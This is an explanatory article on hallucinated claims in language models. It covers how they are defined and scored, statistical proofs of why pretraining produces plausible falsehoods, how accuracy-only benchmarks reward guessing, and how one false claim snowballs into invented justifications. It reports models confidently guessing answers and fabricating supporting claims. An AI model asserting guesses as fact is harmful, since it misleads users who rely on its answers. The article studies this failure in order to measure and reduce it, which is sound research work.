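# Hallucinated Claims in Pretrained Language Models and Their Removal by Repeated Self-Revision

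## What hallucinated claims are and how they are counted

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Large models write fluent prose on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. For example, a birth date may be wrong by three years, or a reference may point to a paper that does not exist. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. Because these models can also read and edit, one simple possible remedy is to ask a model to find and remove the false statements in its own text, perhaps several times over. Whether this works depends on how well the model can detect its own errors and, more than one might expect, on how those errors are counted.

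### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A simple sampling procedure draws one of them according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

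P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An imaginary Norwegian botanist, Ines Kordahl, was born in 1931. After the words "Kordahl, born in", a model might give 1934 a probability of 20% and 1931 a probability of 15%, with the rest spread over other years. (For simplicity, this example treats each year as a single token.) About one run in seven then gives the right year, and the sentence reads equally smoothly in every run. The procedure doesn't check the year against a record. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At temperature zero, the procedure always picks the most likely token, which here is 1934.

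In ordinary generation, a token stays in the text once the model samples it. The model can contradict a claim later, but to remove it, the model has to write a second text that replaces the first.

A pretrained model, or base model, has been trained only to predict the text of a large corpus, so it continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then use example answers or rewards to turn it into an assistant, a stage called post-training. The assistant still writes one token at a time, but post-training has changed which tokens are likely. "I am not certain" can become a likely response to an obscure question, and a revised answer can become a likely response to "reread your answer and correct it". Invented facts arise partly from pretraining, which makes a plausible date probable whether or not the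 corpus established the correct one. However, the rates below all come from post-trained models and do not directly apply to their base models.

### What the word covers

A claim, which many papers call an "atomic claim", is a short statement containing one checkable piece of information. A hallucinated claim is a plausible, specific claim that is false or unsupported by the evidence used to check it.

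That definition doesn't specify what the claim conflicts with. If a news article reports 12 injuries and a model's summary gives 20, the summary contradicts its source, even if 20 later turns out to be correct. If a model wrongly answers from memory that Kordahl was born in 1934, the prompt contains no source to contradict, and the claim conflicts with the facts about the world. Early researchers in text generation used "hallucination" for the first kind of failure (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*), and the meaning spread to the second as language models came into general use. Self-revision of text written from memory deals almost entirely with the second kind.

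A false claim conflicts with the facts, whereas an unsupported claim lacks backing in the sources the checker consulted, and some unsupported claims are true. For example, a checker that uses only an encyclopedia will find no support for a correct detail that appeared only in a local newspaper. Most automatic scoring looks for support, so a published "hallucination rate" usually includes some true statements that the checker failed to confirm.

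Several researchers complain that "hallucination" has come to mean any mistake a model makes. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for example, applies the word broadly, to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounds. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes reasoning errors, such as writing 1 + 1 = 3. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

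Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and to classify those errors with a test. The tester rephrases the question, or changes the instructions or sampling settings, without adding any hint. If some version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. The labels depend on how many versions the tester tries, because another rewording can change a confabulation to a semantic illusion but never the reverse. In their experiments, the labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

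Both parts of the proposal matter for revision. A model that can produce 1931 under some wording has a chance of restoring the right year by itself, but it will probably need outside help to correct a confabulation rather than just delete it. If only confident errors count, changing "born in 1934" to "possibly born around 1934" removes a hallucination, but a checker that ignores the hedge would record no improvement.

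### Revising a draft

Suppose a model, asked for a short biography, writes this:

> Ines Kordahl was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1934. She took her doctorate at Oslo in 1958 and won a national science prize in 1971.

The two sentences contain seven claims: her nationality, her profession, her place and year of birth, the place and year of her doctorate, and the prize. Suppose that five are correct, but the true birth year is 1931 and no record mentions a prize. Revision then runs in four steps.

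1. **Draft.** The model writes the text above.
2. **Detect.** The model, or some other checker, decides which claims are probably false. It might flag the birth year and the prize. It might also flag the doctorate by mistake, or miss the prize.
3. **Edit.** The model deletes each flagged claim, weakens it ("born in the early 1930s") or replaces it with another.
4. **Repeat.** The edited text becomes the new draft, and detection starts again.

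A revision pass is one round of detecting and editing. In self-revision, which many papers call intrinsic self-correction, the model that wrote the text does both steps without outside evidence. In evidence-based revision, the checker can consult retrieved documents or use other tools.

A pass can succeed in three ways, which papers often don't distinguish. *Noticing* means that the model marks 1934 as doubtful. *Removing* means that the text no longer states 1934 as a fact. *Correcting* means that the text gives 1931 instead. A model can notice an error and leave it in place. It can also remove 1934 but write 1929, which is also false. The model can delete a year it merely suspects is wrong, but it needs the right year to correct it.

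### Scoring long answers

A long answer is rarely all true or all false, so the usual method is to split it into claims and check each one. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this method to biographies. A model breaks the text into atomic facts, a checker compares each fact with Wikipedia, and the score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. LongFact, a set of prompts that Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, covers many more subjects and comes with a checker called SAFE. For each claim, SAFE has a model write a Google Search query, reads the snippets returned, and repeats this for five steps before deciding whether the results support the claim.

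Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can reject a true claim when the passage that confirms it is in a table or footnote that the search snippet does not show, and can accept a false claim when a vague snippet seems to agree with it. They had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims about research papers, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a cited source contained what the model attributed to it, and SAFE agreed with their consensus 81.8% of the time. That is accurate enough to compare a model at 20% with one at 60%, but not to compare two revision methods that differ by a few points, particularly on a small sample.

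There is a second difficulty, and it bears directly on revision. The share of claims that are true goes up when a model writes less. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by setting a target of K supported claims, the number a reader might want. If an answer contains S supported and N unsupported claims, then

precision = S / (S + N), recall = min(S / K, 1),

and their score, F1@K, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With K set at 7, Kordahl's biography and three possible revisions of it come out as follows.

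| Version | Supported | False or unsupported | Accuracy | Original claims kept | F1@7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 | 2 | 71% | 7 of 7 | 0.71 |
| Everything cut except "Norwegian botanist" | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 of 7 | 0.44 |
| Birth year and prize deleted | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5 of 7 | 0.83 |
| Birth year corrected, prize deleted | 6 | 0 | 100% | 5 of 7 | 0.92 |

All three revisions have the same accuracy, in the sense of precision, although one of them omits most of the biography. Evaluations therefore also need to report retention, the share of the original text's information that survives revision. Retention is also incomplete as a measure. Even a perfect editor of this draft would keep only five of the seven original claims, because the other two should be removed, and retention is the same whether the editor supplies the right birth year or leaves it out.

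Some benchmarks instead judge a fixed number of claims from every answer; Fan and colleagues sample five. This keeps a model that writes long answers from dominating the count. It does not detect a model that makes only safe, general claims, and evaluating revision still requires measuring what the text has lost.

### Short answers and refusals

Answers to short factual questions do not need to be split into separate claims, since each question has one answer. However, the scoring method must account for refusals. Plain accuracy gives a refusal the same score as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing instead of refusing.

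Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test around this problem for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. A grading model then puts each reply into one of four classes. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, whose reference answer is 24.8, a reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the numbers in those classes, the test yields three measures:

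- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a refusal counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all the questions it was asked.

In the launch results of November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered about half of all the questions wrongly, which gives it an index of roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but led the index with 4.8 because it guessed less. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, and the same flaw allows an editor to reach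 perfect accuracy by deleting nearly everything.

### Rates in late 2026

Scores on this test have since risen a great deal. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores relative to the first edition. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with an index of 67 and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the roughly 21% it doesn't get fully right. When it lacks the right answer, it therefore still guesses more often than it refuses or gives a partial answer.

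Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% of the questions they did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, is third at 8%. A model with very little knowledge can have a low rate on this measure if it declines to answer questions it would get wrong.

Invented references, for years the best-known kind of hallucination, have become rare in the newest models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited; 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the test with the same prompts as part of a study of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation, though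 some models still did. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for leading models as at or approaching zero. The rate here is the share of citations in a model's own literature reviews that are fake.

Queen and Zou class a finding as expired when a fifth or less of the original effect remains on the trend across models. Fabricated citations and 21 other findings meet that test. Two related findings, invented names of software packages and hallucinations in specialised subjects, have weakened but do not meet it.

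Hallucinated claims from older models are still in circulation. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories and conservatively estimated that they included 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. Because the estimate covers published citations, it reflects how many authors used the models and how few checked the output, as well as how often the models erred.

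A reference can also exist but not contain what a model attributes to it. HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests for both faults. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the instructions require citations for factual claims at each of the three turns. A judging program extracts the claims, searches the web, and reads the cited sources in full where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the content, so even a true statement counts if it is attributed to the wrong paper.

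Without web search, average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, which writes out reasoning before answering, to 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano. Search lowers these rates, but they remain well above zero. The averages combine two kinds of rate. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of checkable claims that are hallucinated, based on claims sampled from conversations on 100 of the questions in each field. In programming, it is the share of whole responses that contain a hallucination, and even one call to a function that does not exist is enough to count. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the rates were 33.5% of legal claims, 75.3% of research claims, 74.0% of medical claims and 32.2% of programming responses.

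On the research questions, the same model gave a faulty reference for 28.1% of claims, but for 73.8% the source did not support the content of the claim. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because titles recur across the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. Newer versions of these models have since come out, and the task is hard because it requires specialist detail and a matching citation from memory. On LongFact, which covers topics that are well documented on the web, Fan and colleagues report a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without browsing. On HalluHard, GPT-5 without search or thinking mode averaged 71.8%.

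## Why pretraining produces plausible false statements

A base model learns some false statements from its corpus, which contains misprints, rumours and popular misconceptions. It also generates false statements that are not in the corpus, such as a wrong birthday for an obscure botanist, and would do so even if the corpus had no errors. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of real text, and a model can match those frequencies well without distinguishing true statements from the many similar false ones.

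*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024; first posted in 2023) made the first version of this argument. One of its examples is a sentence saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People often write sentences like that, so a good predictor of text has to give them a fair amount of probability. But if a program makes one up, it is almost certainly false.

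Their model of the problem had no prompts and no way to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) added both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and connected hallucination to the much older problem of sorting examples into two classes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature*, retitled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with new experiments on how tests reward guessing. The mathematics is essentially the same in both.

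### Writing and checking

The argument uses a base model to check whether statements are true. If the model often fails to tell true statements from false ones, it must also produce false ones at a related rate when it writes.

- X is a finite set of plausible strings, such as statements or short documents.
- V is the set of valid strings in X and E is the set of errors. Every string belongs to one or the other, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of strings in them. "I don't know" counts as valid.
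- p is the distribution of text in the source from which the corpus is a sample. The source contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the base model, which gives each string x a probability p̂(x).
- err = p̂(E) is the model's error rate, the probability that a string it writes is in E.

In the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a tester flips a fair coin. On heads the tester draws a string from p, which is always valid. On tails the tester picks a string from E, with every error equally likely. The checker sees the string and has to label it valid or not. To use the base model as the checker, one looks up p̂(x) and answers "valid" if it exceeds 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Call the probability of a wrong label err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

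err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)| and T is the set of strings with probability above the threshold.

Ines Kordahl's birthday makes a small test case. Suppose the source sometimes mentions the date but the corpus, being only a sample, never does. Let X consist of 365 statements, one for each day of the year. One is valid and 364 are errors. A model that has learned nothing about the date gives each statement a probability of 1/365, slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker labels all of them errors. It is right whenever the tester picks a false date and wrong whenever the tester draws the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound gives

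err ≥ 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.73%,

and the model's real error rate is 364/365, also 99.73% to two decimal places.

### Why the bound holds

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the checker's mistakes are false strings that it accepts. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

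Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid strings that the checker rejects. Write B for all the strings at or below the threshold. The source produces them with total probability p(B), so they add p(B)/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model must itself give B a probability of at least p(B) − δ. Very little of that can go to valid strings, because there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors:

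p̂(B ∩ E) ≥ p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|.

Adding the two parts gives the bound. Roughly, real text contains many individually improbable statements, and a model that imitates it has to produce improbable statements about as often. If the model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, most of those it produces will be false, because far more improbable statements are false than true.

### Calibration

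The bound is useful only when δ is small. This term measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's text lands above the threshold with how often real text does. An auditor could estimate it by drawing samples from both and counting. Kalai and colleagues compare the requirement that δ be small to expecting a weather forecaster's average forecast to match the share of days on which it rains. The requirement is weak because it concerns a single threshold, and a model that gave every string in X the same probability would meet it without having learned anything.

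Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over text from the source. Suppose one multiplied the probability of every string in T by a factor s and rescaled everything so that the total was again 1. The loss would change by

−p(T) · log s + log(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(T)),

and the slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If the model puts 70% of its probability on T but only 60% of real text falls there, setting s slightly below 1 lowers the loss. So a model that has reached a minimum of the loss, and is flexible enough to make this adjustment, has δ = 0. Real training only approximates such a minimum.

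The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. This only partly supports the argument. As Kalai and Vempala note, the charts cover exam answers, whereas the theory is about the probabilities of whole statements that a model writes unprompted. Calibration also depends on how finely the statements are grouped. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that if all statements go into one group, even a model that gives every statement the same probability can be calibrated, and that only finer groups force a model's probabilities towards the true frequencies.

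### Facts that appear once

The general bound leaves err_iiv unknown. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, one can estimate it from the corpus by counting the facts that occur exactly once.

A corpus might contain ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about a footballer, and one about each of two village doctors. The two statements about the doctors are singletons, because each gives a fact that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%, although the doctors are half of the people mentioned. Alan Turing found that this rate estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will concern something new, which statisticians call the missing mass. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The method works because the singleton rate measures how often one statement is new relative to all the others. If one of the ten statements is removed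 at random, the other nine lack its fact only if it was a singleton, which happens two times in ten.

The next step concerns birthdays that are not in the corpus. The finished model has no information about these dates, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats them as if they were drawn at random after training. The checker's labels are fixed by then, so on these facts it does no better on average than a coin flip. Its error rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. The general bound doubles this rate, which gives at least about the missing mass itself.

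With N training examples and a singleton rate sr (the number of singletons divided by N), the full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here E_c is the set of wrong answers for one person, 364 in the case of a birthday. (If the number varies between questions, the smallest applies.) The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sampling. Suppose the corpus has 100 million statements about birthdays, 20 million of them singletons, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Then

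err ≥ 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − 0 = 18%.

With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the sampling term grows to almost 12 percentage points and the guaranteed error rate drops to about 8%.

This bound can't be raised by much, because the supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to it. The model memorises each birthday in the corpus and says "I don't know" as often as the source does. When it answers about anyone else, it picks a day at random. In the example with 100 million statements, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

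The setting is artificial in that users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them, each fact has one wording, and no fact helps to predict another. In reality, a model that has read that Kordahl took her doctorate in 1958 can rule out a birth in 1850, though it may still be unable to choose between 1931 and 1934. Kalai and Vempala expected further errors when prompts differ from the training text. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination empirically, and Kalai and colleagues say the results, published in 2026, largely confirm it.

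### Errors with other causes

The singleton result predicts few errors on facts that a corpus repeats often. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as predicted, but older models invented references even though most real references are repeated too. Authors want their work to be known, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a personal web page, a CV and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggested limited capacity as one reason why models did so anyway. In 2026, Queen and Zou measured a decline in invented references, which would be expected if the capacity explanation is right, though better training and better refusals could also have caused it.

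A model can also fit a rule poorly even when the corpus contains many examples of it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model uses only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it cannot tell which sentence needs "her mind" and which needs "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it errs at least half the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which do not show the spelling directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

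A model can also copy errors from its training data. If a popular misconception appears often in the corpus, the model gives it a high probability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing.

Writing one token at a time may also lead to false statements, because a model with limited computation may begin a phrase that has no true ending. The order of writing does not cause such errors in principle, since any distribution over whole documents can be written as a series of next-token probabilities.

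### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn that, despite their paper's title, their result does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus.

The bound allows for a model that always says "I don't know" and for one that only repeats its corpus, because both are badly calibrated. Suppose the source gives Kordahl's birthday 80% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 20%. A model that always says "I don't know" puts all its probability on a string that the source produces 20% of the time, so δ is 0.8. The checker rejects the true date, which makes 2 · err_iiv also 0.8, and the lower bound falls to zero or below. The same happens with a model that repeats its corpus. If the missing mass is 20%, δ and 2 · err_iiv are normally both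 0.2. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful program with the same property, which combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which fit the distribution of text.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its corpus. Suppose there are a million such statements and at most a thousand of them are true. If nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true ones, a model that innovates has at least a 99.9% chance of giving some probability to a falsehood. With 95% confidence, at least 98% of the probability it gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. More training data does not change this if the model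 still innovates at the same rate.

The two papers agree more than they seem to, since a model that refuses whenever it has nothing memorised does not innovate, provided refusals occur in the corpus. They disagree about the calculator, which produces correct sums that no corpus contains. Das and Srivastava exclude this case by assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic. They also ran a small experiment with models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The rate of new sentences closely tracked the rate of sentences that judges rejected. However, the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured plausibility more than truth. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on the truth of outputs could reduce hallucination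 without stopping a model from innovating.

A separate argument comes from the theory of computation. Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that, for some possible set of correct answers, every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions. The proof uses a diagonal argument, which lists the computable models and defines the correct answers so that each model in turn fails. News articles have cited it as proof that nobody can stop hallucinations. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance, because an infinite set of questions can have a total probability as close to zero as one likes. For example, a model that failed only on questions longer than a million pages would fail on infinitely many, but users would almost certainly never encounter one. They prove that with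 enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small.

That theorem depends heavily on having enough training data. The singleton rate roughly measures how far a corpus falls short, and there may never be enough data about obscure people. A model can still decline to answer, and Gemini 4's low hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test shows that post-training can teach a great deal of refusal. The claim that hallucination is inevitable is therefore hard to defend in practice for assistants, although some of them still guess often.

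### Why guessing survives post-training

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 is an assistant, not just a pretrained model, so training to match a corpus explains only part of these errors.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests count only correct answers, so even a guess with a small chance of being right scores better on average than a refusal. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions a refusal may score lower than a fair answer that contains some hallucinations.

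Two OpenAI models show how this distorts comparisons. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting even a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

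The size of the penalty determines when a model should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error costs L points, and the model has a probability q of being right. Answering then earns q − L(1 − q) on average. This is more than zero, the score for refusing, when

q > L/(1 + L).

A tester who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above t should therefore set the penalty L to t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. The preprint mistakenly gives 2 points for the 75% threshold. If a calibrated model's best guess for Kordahl's birth year has a 20% chance of being right, a penalty of a quarter of a point makes refusing as good as guessing, and any higher penalty makes refusing better. The Artificial Analysis index sets the penalty at 1, so a model gains on average by guessing when it is more than 50% sure.

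Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several school and university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about a lift's load limit, and a model cannot adjust to a penalty that the question doesn't state. They also propose adding such rules to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if most other tests still reward guessing.

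To test the effect, they applied a simple remedy to four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The questions in this test did not mention a scoring rule.

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Score with penalty of 1, before | Score with penalty of 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
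| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The remedy reduced errors in all four cases, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, all four models scored higher even without the remedy, and the remedy improved their scores further. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the remedy, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error helps only as far as the model can judge its own chance of being right.

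These results show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. They are weaker evidence that models guess because of this reward, since none of the experiments trained the same model under two different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the preprint, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence models indirectly, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly based on evaluation scores. Developers can also reward abstention during training, and *I-CALM* (2026) lists several methods that do.

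### What a reviser can and cannot change

A base model is unlikely to retract a false statement. Kalai and Vempala remark that if no sentence in the training text breaks off with an admission of ignorance, the model is unlikely to produce one that does. When an assistant is asked to reread a finished draft, its final text does not have to resemble the training text. It can leave out every date it is unsure of, even though real biographies are full of dates.

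The bound still applies to the drafting and editing taken together, but δ can now be large. For example, the model that memorises the birthdays in its corpus and guesses the rest has an error rate of about 20%. If a reviser replaces each guessed date with "I don't know", the error rate falls to zero and δ rises to about 0.2. The reviser could find the guesses without outside help by running the model several times, because memorised dates stay the same and guesses change. The difference is much less clear in real models, and a misconception copied from the corpus can look exactly like a memorised fact.

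Revision does not make the model more likely to supply the right date for a birthday it never saw in training. In the proof, the unseen birthdays can be drawn after training has finished, and they can equally be drawn after the model has drafted, reread and edited its text any number of times, so nothing it computes depends on them. A replacement date therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, the same as the original guess, and replacing every guess instead of deleting it would not change the error rate.

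A model has a better chance of correcting errors that come from a poor fit. DeepSeek-V3 had access to the spelling of DEEPSEEK, so a second attempt that went letter by letter could have corrected its count. A different prompt may likewise recover a reference that appears many times in the corpus. When a model has stored such facts unreliably, Kalai and Vempala recommend that it consult a database as it writes, and they note that even one built entirely from the training data could help. If the corpus never contained a person's birthday, the date has to come from another source.

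## How one false claim leads to others in the same text

Ines Kordahl was born in 1931 and finished her doctorate in 1958, when she was about 27. A draft that gives the correct year for her doctorate but puts her birth in 1934 may go on to say that she finished at 24, which fits both of the draft's dates but is also false. The singleton argument does not cover this second error, because it treats each fact separately.

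The second error arises because a model builds on the text it has already written. Before the model wrote the year, 1931 was nearly as likely as 1934. Once the sampling procedure picked 1934, the year stayed in the text, and the model computed every later probability from a text in which Kordahl was born in 1934. Some models can delete text they have already written, but they need special training or a different design. Researchers call this process snowballing: one false claim in a text makes further false claims more likely.

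### Answering before working it out

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, designed so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it:

- **Primes.** Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer is always yes, so a model that answers no has to invent factors.
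- **Senators.** Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer is always no, so a model that answers yes has to name someone who did not.
- **Flights.** Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one city to another? The answer is always no, so a model that answers yes has to invent a flight.

GPT-4 began its replies to yes-or-no questions with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. Both models do a fixed amount of computation per token, and theoretical results suggest this is too little to answer a hard question about primes or routes in one step. The first word was therefore often a guess, which the model then justified in the rest of the reply. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

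Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim from these explanations in a new session, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain most of these errors, and a model that rereads its draft has a real chance of finding them. However, the correct answer in these checks was always some form of "no", so the percentages do not show how often the models would also reject a true claim, which matters just as much for revision.

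Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed most of the wrong answers. The error rate fell to zero on questions about senators, at most 10% on questions about primes and at most 30% on questions about flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because one mistake in the reasoning led to others. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an admission of the mistake and then the right solution. They had seen GPT-4 correct itself this way a few times.

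Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, so the error rates from 2023 are weak evidence about current models. A biography also differs from a yes/no question because it has no single answer for the rest of the text to support. Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing also happens in open-ended writing, but did not test this.

### The compounding-error argument

A simpler and more pessimistic argument is that errors must build up in any text that a model writes token by token. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put it in one line. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

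P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With a per-token error rate e of 1%, a text of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. Reducing e to 0.1% raises these chances to 90% and 37%. LeCun concluded that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign". He used the same argument to explain hallucinations in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), but called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

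The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

If errors were independent, snowballing could not happen. A false birth year would leave every later claim as likely to be true as before. The share of false claims would be the same at the end of a text as at the start, though a longer text would still be less likely to be free of errors. If snowballing is real, LeCun's formula, which assumes independence, underestimates the harm from an early error.

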